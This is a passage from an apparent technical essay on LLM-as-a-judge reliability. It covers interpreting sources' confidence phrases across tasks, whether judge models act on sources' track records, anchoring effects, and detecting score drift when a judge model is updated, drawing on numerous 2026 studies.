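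The order of the markers was also unstable, with an average correlation of 0.21 between sets. The correlation was still 0.21 when Liu and colleagues kept only markers with at least 100 uses, so small samples don't explain the instability. A marker's accuracy did, however, rise and fall with the model's overall accuracy on a set, with an average correlation of 0.76. Answers marked "probably" were more often right on easy questions largely because the model was more accurate on those questions overall.

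### A record from easy work

Suppose a developer learns model B's habits from 1,000 easy repairs, of which 900 work. B writes "probably fine" on 270 of the working repairs and 60 of the faulty ones, so a repair that B describes this way has an 82% chance of working.

The developer then gives B harder jobs, and only 400 of the next 1,000 repairs work. If B uses the phrase as before, on 30% of working repairs and 60% of faulty ones, it calls 120 working repairs and 360 faulty ones "probably fine". A repair described this way now has a 25% chance of working, but a judge using the old record still puts the chance at 82%. B also gains an unfair advantage if the judge compares its work on hard jobs with A's on easy ones, using records that ignore the difference in difficulty.

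Most of this error is easy to correct with the phrase's likelihood ratio, which is 30/60. Multiplying the new starting odds of 400 to 600 by this ratio gives odds of 1 to 3, or 25%. The developer needs only a rough estimate of B's overall success rate on the new jobs, and checking 100 repairs would give one with a standard error of about 5 points.

The correction is less accurate if B's habits change with difficulty, as the unstable rankings suggest they often will. Suppose B grows cautious and writes "probably fine" on 60% of hard repairs, whether or not they work. The phrase then carries no information, so the true chance that a repair works is 40%. The updated estimate of 25% is 15 points too low, but it is still closer than the old estimate of 82%, which is 42 points too high. Since models also tend to become more overconfident as questions get harder, a developer should check at least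 a few cases where B sounds sure.

Some evidence better supports carrying corrections over from one task to another. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, had three models rate how confident an answer sounded, fitted a curve that converted the ratings into chances of being correct, and then rewrote the answer with hedges to match. Calibration error fell by 38% to 43% with curves fitted on the same set of questions, and by 12% to 47% with curves fitted on a different set. The five source models sounded too sure on all three sets, by an average of 5, 29 and 36 points, so a correction learned on any one set also moved confidence in the right direction on the others.

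But these corrections mostly lowered the general level of confidence. The wording hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. Asking the models to hedge helped little. Yeh and colleagues therefore show that a judge can usefully discount a source on a new subject, but not that it can tell which of the source's answers to doubt.

It can also matter which task a correction is fitted on. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, corrections fitted on school maths problems improved calibration on a harder version, while corrections fitted on the harder problems generally made calibration worse on the ordinary ones. Those corrections adjusted probabilities computed from the model's output, but the same could happen with words. If a source overstates by 10 points on easy work and 30 on hard work, taking 10 points off the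 hard work reduces the overstatement from 30 to 20, but taking 30 off the easy work turns a 10-point overstatement into a 20-point understatement. Yeh and colleagues didn't find this problem, as the curve from their most overstated set still cut the error on the least overstated one by 22%.

Similarity between tasks also seems to matter. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that corrections to uncertainty scores transferred fairly well between a trivia set and a science set, but less well to and from PopQA. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the instability to differences in difficulty, citing rank correlations of only 0.38 and 0.26 for two models between an easy and a hard set of maths problems. Yet the same two models averaged 0.12 and 0.11 across all the study's sets, so changing the subject may disturb the order of a model's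 hedges more than changing the difficulty within one subject.

### What separate records cost

Judges could still learn how each source uses its words by keeping a separate record for each kind of task. The within-task errors suggest that this would work reasonably well if the tasks are narrow. Liu and colleagues found average errors of 6 to 10 points on sets on maths, medicine or law, but 14 and 16 points on two sets that mixed many subjects. A record may therefore need to cover something as narrow as "repairs to the payment program" rather than all "coding".

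A record for a single task needs many checked cases. Liu and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in a marker's accuracy at about 23 points with 10 uses, 10 points with 50 and 5 points with 200. If these are the usual 95% margins on either side, the typical error is about 9 points with 10 uses and 4 points with 50. In their study, having a record for the right task reduced the average error by about 9.5 points, so chance error could cancel most of that gain if the record had only 10 uses of each marker.

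To track five phrases on ten kinds of task, a developer needs 2,500 checked answers per source at 50 uses of each phrase per task, or 10,000 at 200 uses. If a phrase is rare, appearing in one answer in 20, the developer has to collect 1,000 answers to find 50 uses, but a program can pick out those 50 so that nobody has to check the other 950. Checking only the 50 gives the phrase's accuracy on that task. To update the estimate when the difficulty changes, the developer also needs a sample of answers without the phrase.

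Pooling can reduce the number of checks. A developer could assume that each task and each phrase shifts the log-odds of success by its own fixed amount, which leaves 14 numbers to estimate instead of 50. This is reasonable only if phrases keep their relative strength from task to task. In Liu and Cohan's results, Llama 3.3 70B comes close, with a rank agreement of 0.80 among its hedges, but Gemini 3 Flash has an agreement of only 0.03. These figures concern internal confidence, so the developer would still have to test the assumption against actual results.

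A record also has to stay accurate as the model changes, and *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) gives some reason to think it could. The paper reports that a separate "companion", which estimates a model's confidence, still worked at stages of the model's training other than the one it was trained at, with calibration errors of 9 to 12 points. It was less reliable on later versions of a model trained with a different method. The companion doesn't rely on a learned list of phrases, so the result may not extend to a record of what "probably" means.

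With separate records, the case for learning how a source uses words therefore still holds where the source does a lot of the same kind of work and someone checks much of it anyway. A company that gives B thousands of payment repairs a month, and sees within days which ones failed, could keep such a record with little extra work. A judge that receives a different kind of task every day could not. Even for the company, the words may add little, because the checks that show what "probably fine" means also show how often B's payment repairs work. B's success rate on the 1,000 easy repairs was 90%. Knowing whether B had used the phrase changed the estimate to 82% or 94%, but a company that accepts any repair with at least an 80% chance of working would accept the repair either way.

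## Whether language models act on what they learn about a source

A record of a source's habits helps only if the judge uses it. People can learn what a speaker means by "probably" from a few examples, though many lose track when following two speakers. Memory shouldn't be the difficulty for a language model, because its prompt can include both speakers' records. But in experiments so far, models often identify which of two sources deserves less trust and then treat the two alike.

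### How models read words of probability

A judge needs a sensible default reading of a word before it can adjust that reading for one source. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on 11 probability words and phrases, with no speaker or event attached. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people did and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but they gave somewhat higher numbers for most of the others. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged 51 among the models and 37 among people. The numbers also varied most between models for this word.

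The researchers then tested whether each model could interpret its own words. They gave the model a random number, had it choose a word for that number, and asked it in a separate query to turn the word back into a number. This is much like a judge reading a report by another copy of itself. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15.0. Four small models missed by 26 to 28 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. A small model acting as a judge may therefore misread a source badly even if the source has no unusual habits of wording.

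In a real report, a judge often has its own opinion of the claim that a word like "likely" describes. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether this opinion affects how it interprets the word. Ten models and 94 people read sentences in which a named person believed something to be "likely", "doubtful" and so on, and estimated the probability that person had in mind. For claims that were impossible to check, such as whether a stranger's boss has two pets, seven of the ten models matched the most common human answers better than the average person did.

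The researchers then switched to easy trivia, half of it true and half false. The six best models estimated the speaker's confidence as 7 points lower on average when the claim was false, even though the speaker had used the same words. On a further 400 science statements, nine of the ten models showed a gap between true and false claims, mostly of 6 to 17 points. People's estimates of the speaker's confidence on the trivia shifted much less.

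A small shift in how a judge reads "probable" is defensible, since someone who applies the word to a plain falsehood may mean the lower end of the range it covers. But suppose a judge suspects that B's repair is faulty and therefore reads B's "probably fine" as a weak claim. If it then combines that weak claim with its own suspicion, it counts the suspicion twice.

Petridis and colleagues measured what each model takes a word to mean by default. Their method can't detect this distortion because it doesn't include any claims. Belem and colleagues could detect it, but their speakers had no history, so the models couldn't learn any speaker's habits. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the distortion may be smaller or larger in current ones.

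### Two speakers and a price for asking

Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, gave models a chance to learn how two speakers differ and act on it. In their game, Build What I Mean, a model places colored blocks according to written instructions, 20 from "Pragmatic Pia" and 20 from "Literal Lisa". Each speaker leaves out the color or number of blocks in 12 of the 20. The natural guess is that the missing detail matches the last stack, which is right all 12 times for Pia but only 4 times for Lisa. After every attempt, the model sees what the speaker wanted.

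In the first version of the experiment, each model played 30 sessions and rated its confidence from 1 to 4 after each attempt. When the instructions were complete, all three models were accurate and confident with both speakers. When something was missing, they were less confident with Lisa.

The second version replaced the ratings with points. A model earned 10 points for a correct structure and lost 10 for a wrong one. It could also ask one question per instruction, which always got a correct answer but lost it 5 points, so asking and then building correctly earned 5 points. If the natural guess is right with probability p, following it earns 20p − 10 points on average, so a model should ask whenever p is below 75%. The best policy is to ask Lisa about every missing detail and never to ask Pia. With perfect building, this policy would score 340 points over the session, compared with 280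 for asking both speakers every time and 240 for always guessing.

| Model | Drop in confidence with Lisa | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.10 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

GPT 5.1 lost the most confidence in Lisa but never asked her anything. In the first version, it sometimes abandoned the natural guess with her, but a different guess is seldom right, and a question would have settled it. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about nearly every missing detail, whoever was speaking. Claude Opus 4.5 asked Lisa one more question than Pia, which could be chance, since the second version used only four lists of instructions. Claude had also barely distinguished the speakers in its ratings, so its failure to act on the difference between them may have been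 as much a failure to learn it.

People's confidence differed more between the speakers than any model's did. Participants could also type questions, although they received no answers. Half of them asked at least one, and these 40 people asked questions on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's. The difference was modest but in the right direction, even though no points were at stake.

The models' comments afterwards correctly described Pia as easier to follow, but wrongly described Lisa as leaving out information more often. A judge that wrote its own notes on each source could similarly record a habit the source doesn't have. The tested models were also favorable cases, because Bila and colleagues had dropped Llama 3 70B and Grok 4.1 after a pilot in which both models' confidence stayed at the maximum.

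A judge faces a similar choice when it can request test logs or run a resource-intensive check. It should devote more of its resources to checking the source whose summaries have misled it. GPT 5.1's behavior suggests that a judge might lower its stated confidence in A's report but still accept the report unchecked.

### Swapping the track records

A developer can test whether a model uses track records by swapping the records of two sources and seeing whether the model's choices change. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Epistemic Context Learning* with two small models, the 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. Each model saw five earlier questions with two peers' answers, then a new question with their answers to it. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. The researchers had first trained the models on this setup with reinforcement learning,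 rewarding correct final answers.

They then reversed the peers' roles for the new question only, so the peer with the perfect record was now wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done very badly. The table shows accuracy when the peers also gave their reasoning for the new question.

| Model and task | Usual roles | Roles reversed | Both peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
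| Llama, maths | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen, coding | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama, coding | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |

The reversal made almost no difference. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 37 maths problems and 74 coding problems, so the largest drop amounts to two problems. When the peers gave answers without reasoning, accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points in three cases and rose by 8 in the fourth. This suggests that the models used the record somewhat, but far less than a perfect record justified.

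The last column shows that the models did depend on their peers, since they usually went wrong when both new answers were wrong. They chose between those answers by how convincing each looked. Ignoring a peer's record is partly sensible when the reasoning is visible, because a sound argument is sound even from a peer with a poor record. It is less sensible with a remark like "excellent", which offers no reasoning to examine. The models also had a harder task than a judge with a proper record would have, because they had to work out for themselves which of the peers' past answers were correct.

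Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, removed this difficulty and tested 13 newer models, most of them larger. In their scenarios, two sources disagree about a fact, such as where something is or which version is current. Later checks had confirmed 7 of one source's 8 earlier reports and 4 of the other's 8. The rest of the evidence was matched. If the records are taken at face value, the better source has a 7 in 8 chance of being right, because a source that is right half the time on a question with two possible answers adds no information.

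The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate query, which account the model supported. They then swapped the records. The swap effect in the table is the change in how often a model supported an account when that account's source went from the worse record to the better one. Zero means the records made no difference, and 100 means the model always supported the account from the source with the better record.

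| Model | Identified the better record | Swap effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |

Some recent models act on what they know about a source, but others that know it just as well don't. A judge's ability to describe the records correctly is almost no help in predicting whether it will act on them, so the developer has to run the swap on that judge to find out.

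*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) describes a test in which peers earn trust by having agreed with the model's own earlier answers. A judge that relied on such a record of agreement would favor sources that answer as it does, including those that make the same mistakes.

### Getting a judge to use the record

Zhou and colleagues got better results by splitting the task into two steps. In the first, the model sees only the peers' past answers and writes a summary of how reliable each peer is. In the second, it sees the new question, the peers' new answers and its own summary. A persuasive new answer can't distract the model while it assesses the record, because it hasn't seen that answer yet.

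These two steps helped both small models even without further training. When the peers gave their reasoning, accuracy rose by 7 to 11 points. On coding problems with answers alone, it rose by about 26 points, from 50.0% to 75.7% for Qwen and from 37.8% to 63.5% for Llama. Training on the two steps, with an extra reward for naming the reliable peer in the first, raised Qwen's accuracy from 86.5% to 100% on both tasks when it could see the peers' reasoning. The same reward made results worse when the model saw everything at once. On coding problems with answers alone, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 55.4%, because the model learned to identify the reliable peer from clues in the new answers and still neglected the record.

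The researchers also tried the two steps on larger models without training them. Four peers answered exam questions, and three of them argued for wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.4% when it saw the new answers without any record, and 96.7% with the two-step method. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from having a record and how much from reading it first. But the reversal test shows that Gemini relied on the record, because its accuracy fell to 46.7% when the trusted peer was wrong. DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy fell from 92.2% to 52.2%, while that of GPT-5-mini, which had gained little from the record, fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%.

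A judge that uses a record therefore does worse when the record is out of date. Gemini gained 12 points when the pattern held and lost 38 when it broke. At those rates, using the record helps on average only if the pattern holds more than about three-quarters of the time. Real sources rarely switch from always right to always wrong, so the loss would normally be smaller. But a new version of a model can differ greatly from the old one, as Claude Sonnet 4 did from Sonnet 3.7 in its stated confidence.

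Zhang and colleagues tested several prompt changes on three Qwen models. Restating the facts about the sources just before the decision raised the swap effect from 1 to 26 points for one model with 27 billion parameters and from 5 to 14 for another. Arranging the same facts in a ledger added little. Adding a general rule about how to weigh evidence raised the effect to about 65 points for both. The third, a smaller model with 9 billion parameters, stayed below 1 point with every prompt. For a judge of A and B, this suggests that the prompt should include each source's record and an explicit rule for applying it.

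A vaguer instruction to be critical is less promising. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) had six models estimate a figure from a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed. In one scenario, a source backed its estimate of customer retention with a margin of error far too narrow for its 2,400 customers. Every model identified the flaw at least 95% of the time when shown this claim alone. When the claim appeared in the chat, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned it in only 12% to 29% of cases. When they did question it, they still went on to endorse the source about half to three quarters of the time.

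Across this and two other subjects, Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist that named the exact statistical errors to look for. The results were more mixed than their conclusion that such prompts produce blanket skepticism. On a scale where 1 means adopting the source's estimate completely, Claude Opus 4.5 with the checklist gave the source 0.39 less weight when its statistics were impossible and 0.18 less when they were valid. GPT-5.4 was fairly selective, with reductions of 0.22 and 0.04. Qwen and OLMo models gave the source more weight in both cases. Likewise, a judge told to distrust confident language could mark down B, whose confidence is justified, along with A.

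### Earlier scores as anchors

Judges can also react too much to information about the past. Anchoring is the tendency to move an estimate toward a number one has just seen, even an irrelevant one. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) looked for it in eight models that scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts also said that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and a random earlier score, always below 4.

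Seven of the eight judges gave the same text lower scores when they saw this note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, which cut the share of texts they passed by 22 and 14 percentage points. The effect was small for two of the other judges and unclear for a third. It was weakest for code reviews, where scores fell by 0.05 points on average, compared with about 0.3 for other kinds of text. The judges didn't know that the scores in the note were random, and a human grader might also take a low mark on an earlier draft as a warning.

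The size of the earlier score didn't always matter. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 lowered its score by about 0.64 points whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27. This is a problem for anyone who puts a correction in a judge's prompt, because the correction works only if the judge adjusts its score appropriately for the number it is given.

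Two standard remedies, a warning to disregard earlier scores and an instruction to reason step by step, did not help on that same summary. GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with the warning, and 0.63 with the step-by-step instruction.

The warning did work on a different task. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify 219 marketing messages that an earlier system had labeled correctly. Showing GPT-4.1 a false earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the model saw the false label. Among 222 other messages that the earlier system had labeled wrongly, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% without seeing the earlier label and 11.3% when it saw it.

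A judge that reads "A's 'excellent' repairs work 70% of the time" might lower A's score because 70% looks low, without reading "excellent" any differently. A developer can check for this by showing the judge the record of a model whose work it isn't grading. If the scores still move, the judge is reacting to the number itself. The experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues had no such control, so it can't show how much of the drop came from the earlier score and how much from the attempt number beside it.

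### What a test of vocabulary would need

None of these experiments tests whether a judge can learn that a word of praise or confidence means less from one source than from another, and there seems to be no published study that does. Build What I Mean comes closest, because the model has to learn what a speaker means by leaving something out. The experiments by Zhou and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues concern how often a source is right rather than how it uses words.

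Models A and B from the earlier example are each right 60% of the time, so a judge that tracked only reliability would have no reason to treat them differently. But an answer marked "I am confident" has a 69% chance of being right when A writes it and a 94% chance when B does. A judge could pass every test of peer reliability and still miss this difference. Conversely, a judge might read each source's words correctly and fail to notice that one source had become less accurate overall.

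A direct test could use these two records. The judge would see the same answer from A and from B, with "I am confident" in both, and estimate the chance that each is right. The researchers would then swap the records and leave everything else unchanged. A judge that had learned how each source uses the phrase would raise its estimate for A from 69% to 94% and lower its estimate for B from 94% to 69%. A judge that tracked only overall reliability would give both sources the same estimate before and after the swap. The test should also include answers without the phrase, where the correct estimates are 27% for A and 44% for B, because a judge that only discounts A's statements of confidence might miss that it is a bad sign when A omits the phrase.

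Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to do this arithmetic outside the judge. A language model can still do the part that requires understanding language, such as recognizing that "pretty sure this works" belongs in the same category as "I am confident". An ordinary program can then look up the source's record and apply Bayes' rule, and it will use the record every time.

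## Whether the judge's own scale stays fixed

A developer measures each source's correction using a particular judge, so the correction can become inaccurate when the judge changes. In the earlier example, the judge passed 90% of model A's working repairs and 30% of its faulty ones, and a developer who knew those rates could recover A's true success rate of 70%. Suppose a stricter version of the judge passes only 75% and 15%. It passes 57% of A's repairs overall, and the old correction gives an estimate of 45%. If the rates for model B also drop by 15 points, B's estimate falls to 45% too. The two models still look equal, but both appear much worse than they did last month.

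### Three updates that failed in different ways

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether a newer judge is stricter than the one it replaces, as many developers expect. They studied updates to three open models: Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, Gemma 3 to 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2. They ran fixed copies of every version so that no provider could change a model during the study. The versions scored research proposals from a set of 348, which came from machine learning conference submissions and included 48 anchors: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary.

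Zhang and Yang describe a judge as a function that weighs several criteria and turns the total into a score:

score = g(w₁ × soundness + w₂ × evidence + w₃ × novelty + b)

An update can change b, the weights or g. If only b changes, every total moves by the same amount and the proposals stay in order, so a developer can convert old scores into new ones. If the weights change, some proposals swap places. Suppose one proposal rates 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another rates 4 and 8. A judge that weighs the two criteria equally gives both a 6, while a judge that gives soundness three quarters of the weight gives them 7 and 5. No conversion can turn two identical 6s into a 7 and a 5, so the developer has to rescore the old work or keep the old judge. If g becomes nearly flat, different totals produce the same score, and the developer should not use the new judge.

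The table shows the shifts for proposals outside the anchor set, in standard deviations of the scores. The last column gives the distance between the average scores of the sound and flawed anchors before and after the update, in the same units.

| Update | Average shift | Top 30% replaced | Tied pairs | Sound–flawed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% | 1.88 to 3.17 |
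| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 39% | 26% | 1.00 to 3.92 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% | 0.73 to 0.24 |

Qwen's scale mostly shifted. When Zhang and Yang fitted a two-number conversion to 40 or more ordinary proposals, it typically removed about three quarters of the average shift, but it explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals moved. Much of the turnover in Qwen's top 30% was noise, since scoring the same proposals twice with one version replaced 24% to 29% of that group.

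Gemma's average score shifted only slightly, but the order of the proposals changed. The new version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of the proposals and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third. This may well have been an improvement, since Gemma 4's scores correlated at 0.59 with human reviewers' ratings of soundness, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five versions. A developer might therefore want the new judge, but would have to rescore the old proposals with it before comparing them with new ones.

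The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but its explanations were still specific to each proposal and shared less than 5% of their three-word phrases on average. When Zhang and Yang prompted it to list defects without giving a score, it listed more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones (8.75 against 8.0). The old version had listed slightly fewer in the flawed ones. So the new version could still detect faults, but its scores no longer reflected them. A developer who spot-checked a few explanations would probably have approved this judge.

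The collapse depended on the prompt and the type of work. Rewording the scoring instructions reduced the share of anchors that received the most common score from 90% to 65%. On 48 pieces of code, the same version gave the most common score only 31% of the time, although it was much more lenient than its predecessor. Averaging the scores of several judges isn't a reliable safeguard against such a failure. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) shows that a larger panel does not average out judges that fail in a biased way.

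### What the new version reacts to

Zhang and Yang tested whether the gap arose because the newer versions of Qwen and Gemma knew more about the subject. Giving the old and new versions the same facts about each proposal narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance. General background facts that were not about the proposal narrowed it at least as much, so the extra text seems to have mattered more than its content. The facts about each proposal came from a language model and covered few of the weaknesses that reviewers had found, so a better set might have narrowed the gap more.

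Another of their tests bears more directly on words of praise. They took a list of defects from one proposal and attached it to a different, sound one. The old Qwen lowered its scores by 0.95 points and the new one by 0.30, while both versions of Gemma lowered theirs by 0.27. An update can therefore change how strongly a judge reacts to an authoritative but irrelevant remark.

The same could happen with A's "excellent". If the old judge added a point for the word and the new one adds nothing, a developer who keeps subtracting a point will underrate A. The judge's scores for plainly worded repairs might not change, so anchors without the word would not reveal the problem. An anchor set that includes the same repairs with and without "excellent" would show how much the current judge adds for it.

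### A check before switching judges

Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge on anchors before using it, which takes about 200 calls to the model. The developer first checks whether the scores have collapsed, meaning that more than half the anchors get the same score or that sound and flawed anchors score less than 0.30 standard deviations apart. The developer then checks whether the old and new versions agree with each other on the ranking less than each agrees with itself on a second run. Finally, the developer checks whether the two versions disagree on whether an anchor passes for more than 10% of the anchors. The developer uses these results to decide whether to reject the new judge, rescore old work or convert the scores.

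They then tried the check on two updates that had not been used to set its thresholds. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations, while DeepSeek's larger model was more lenient than its smaller one by 0.42. By the check's thresholds, the scores needed converting in both cases. On 220 further proposals, the two GPT versions disagreed on 33% of pass decisions, and a conversion fitted to the anchors reduced this to 19%.

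The check is less clear-cut than the three categories suggest. In the trials on GPT and DeepSeek, Zhang and Yang applied only the tests for collapse and for disagreement at the pass mark. If the ranking test were applied literally, a developer would also have to rescore after the Qwen update, because the two versions' rank correlation was 0.61, while each version's correlation with itself was about 0.7. The anchors also overestimated the size of Gemma's shift (0.30 against 0.11) and underestimated GPT's (0.45 against 0.73).

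### Severity in essay scoring

Even without an update, judges can differ greatly in severity, the tendency to score higher or lower than a reference for the same work. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them, a difference of 219 points. Yet their correlations with the human scores, the usual measure of agreement, were similar, at 0.50 and 0.53. Correlation can't detect severity because subtracting 189 points from every score leaves it unchanged.

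On four sets of English essays, pairs of trained human raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the range of the models' averages was 15% to 33% of the scale. If one judge scores A's work and another scores B's, the difference between the judges could easily be larger than any difference between A and B.

Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models. All five shifted by more than chance would explain, and the direction varied even within one product line.

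| Change of judge | Average shift (points in 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The largest of these shifts was 13% of the scale. If a school had switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its average would have fallen by 133 points even if its students wrote as before. Anchoring each version to 100 essays with human scores removed the false decline on average, though any one attempt was typically off by about 7 points.

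Anchoring did much less for individual essays. An uncorrected judge was typically off by 191 points. Subtracting the judge's average deviation reduced this to 167 points with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Sunkavalli's advice that 30 to 100 essays recover most of the recoverable error is sound, but little of the error was recoverable. The rest came from disagreements about particular essays, which no fixed adjustment can correct. Scoring each essay several times doesn't correct them either, because it makes the judge's scores more stable but no closer to the human ones.

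The error that remains after correction still matters for pass decisions. With a pass mark of 600, the older Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After correction with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong. These figures are only as reliable as the human scores, which came from practice websites that don't say who gave them.

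A judge's severity can also vary with the quality of the work. Compared with people, the judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two of the four English sets. One set showed no such pattern, and another showed the reverse. Where judges compress the scale this way, a better source loses more points than a weaker one. A developer could mistake this for a bias against the better source and correct its scores separately, when a conversion that varied with the score would treat both sources correctly.

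A severity correction may no longer hold if the instructions change. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese instructions, the models' order from harshest to most lenient stayed nearly the same, but rewording the English instructions changed it considerably. Anchors should therefore use the same prompt and the same kind of work as the real scoring.

### Separating a change in the source from a change in the judge

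Suppose again that A's average score falls from 8 to 7. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes how to use anchors to tell whether A or the judge has changed. Before monitoring starts, people grade the anchors, and the developer records the average gap between the judge's scores and theirs. During monitoring, the current judge regularly rescores some of the anchors alongside A's new work. If the gap changes, the judge must have changed.

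For example, suppose experts gave 200 old repairs an average score of 6.5, and the judge gave the same repairs an average of 6.8 when A's new repairs were averaging 8. The table shows four possible results a month later.

| A's new repairs | Anchors | Shift in the judge | A's score on the old scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 6.8 | none | 7.0 |
| 7.0 | 5.8 | −1.0 | 8.0 |
| 7.0 | 6.4 | −0.4 | 7.4 |
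| 8.0 | 7.3 | +0.5 | 7.5 |

In the first row, either A's repairs are worse or its tasks are harder. In the second row, only the judge has changed. In the third row, the judge accounts for 0.4 points of the fall and A for the other 0.6. The last row is the easiest to overlook because the judge's increased leniency masks a decline in A's work. The subtraction assumes that the judge shifts equally on all work, but it clearly did not do so after the Gemma update.

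Real scores vary at random, so the developer needs a rule for deciding when the gap has really changed. One common rule is to run a standard statistical test on recent anchors every time a new score arrives. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows as tests are repeated. In Li's simulations, this rule raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

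Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. An imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit, and each anchor score multiplies the bettor's wealth by

1 + stake × (old average gap − current gap)

This version bets that the judge has become stricter, and a second bettor bets that it has become more lenient. The gaps run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning that the judge and the human grader agree. The stake can depend only on past scores. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, so the chance that a bettor's wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, however often the developer checks the results. With five criteria and two directions, there are ten bettors, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

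When the judge becomes stricter, the wealth grows. In one test, Li told the judge to score more strictly, which lowered its helpfulness scores by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.076 on the scale used for the bets. With a stake of 1 and no noise, each anchor would multiply the wealth by 1.076, so the wealth would reach 100 after 63 anchors. The experiment used one anchor for every five new items, and the alarm typically came after 370 items, or 74 anchors.

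The developer also needs an alarm for falls in A's scores, but a stricter judge can set that off too. After it goes off, Li's rule waits for a fixed number of further items before attributing the fall to the source. If the anchor alarm has gone off by then, the rule reports that the judge changed. In 120 runs with the stricter judge, half of which also included a real decline in the source, the rule was right 91 times with a wait of 50 items and 110 times with a wait of 300. On a second dataset, where the new prompt lowered scores more, the rule was right in all 120 runs with a wait of 300.

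With too few anchors, the rule can attribute a change in the judge to the source, which can be worse than missing the change. In another test, with a large artificial drop in the judge's scores, Li used 50 anchors and rescored one for every 20 new items. Only the judge had changed, but the source alarm usually went off first, and the rule attributed the change to the source in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five items, it never made this error. Detecting small shifts also takes many anchors. A switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash moved most average scores by only 0.02 to 0.07. The smaller set detected this in 4 of 60 runs and the larger one in all 60.

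These numbers apply to continuous monitoring, where the developer doesn't know when a change might happen. A planned update is easier to check, because both versions can score the same anchors on the same day. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, though detecting the 19-point shift took about 100.

If both the judge and A have changed, the rule returns "judge" without showing how much each contributed, and the developer has to re-anchor the judge before assessing A. If the anchors are public, a new judge may also have seen them in training. In Zhang and Yang's study, the new Qwen could identify 29% of the proposals it was asked about, and the old one 12%. The gap between the two versions was somewhat larger on recognized proposals, though these also tended to be older and better.

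### New kinds of cases

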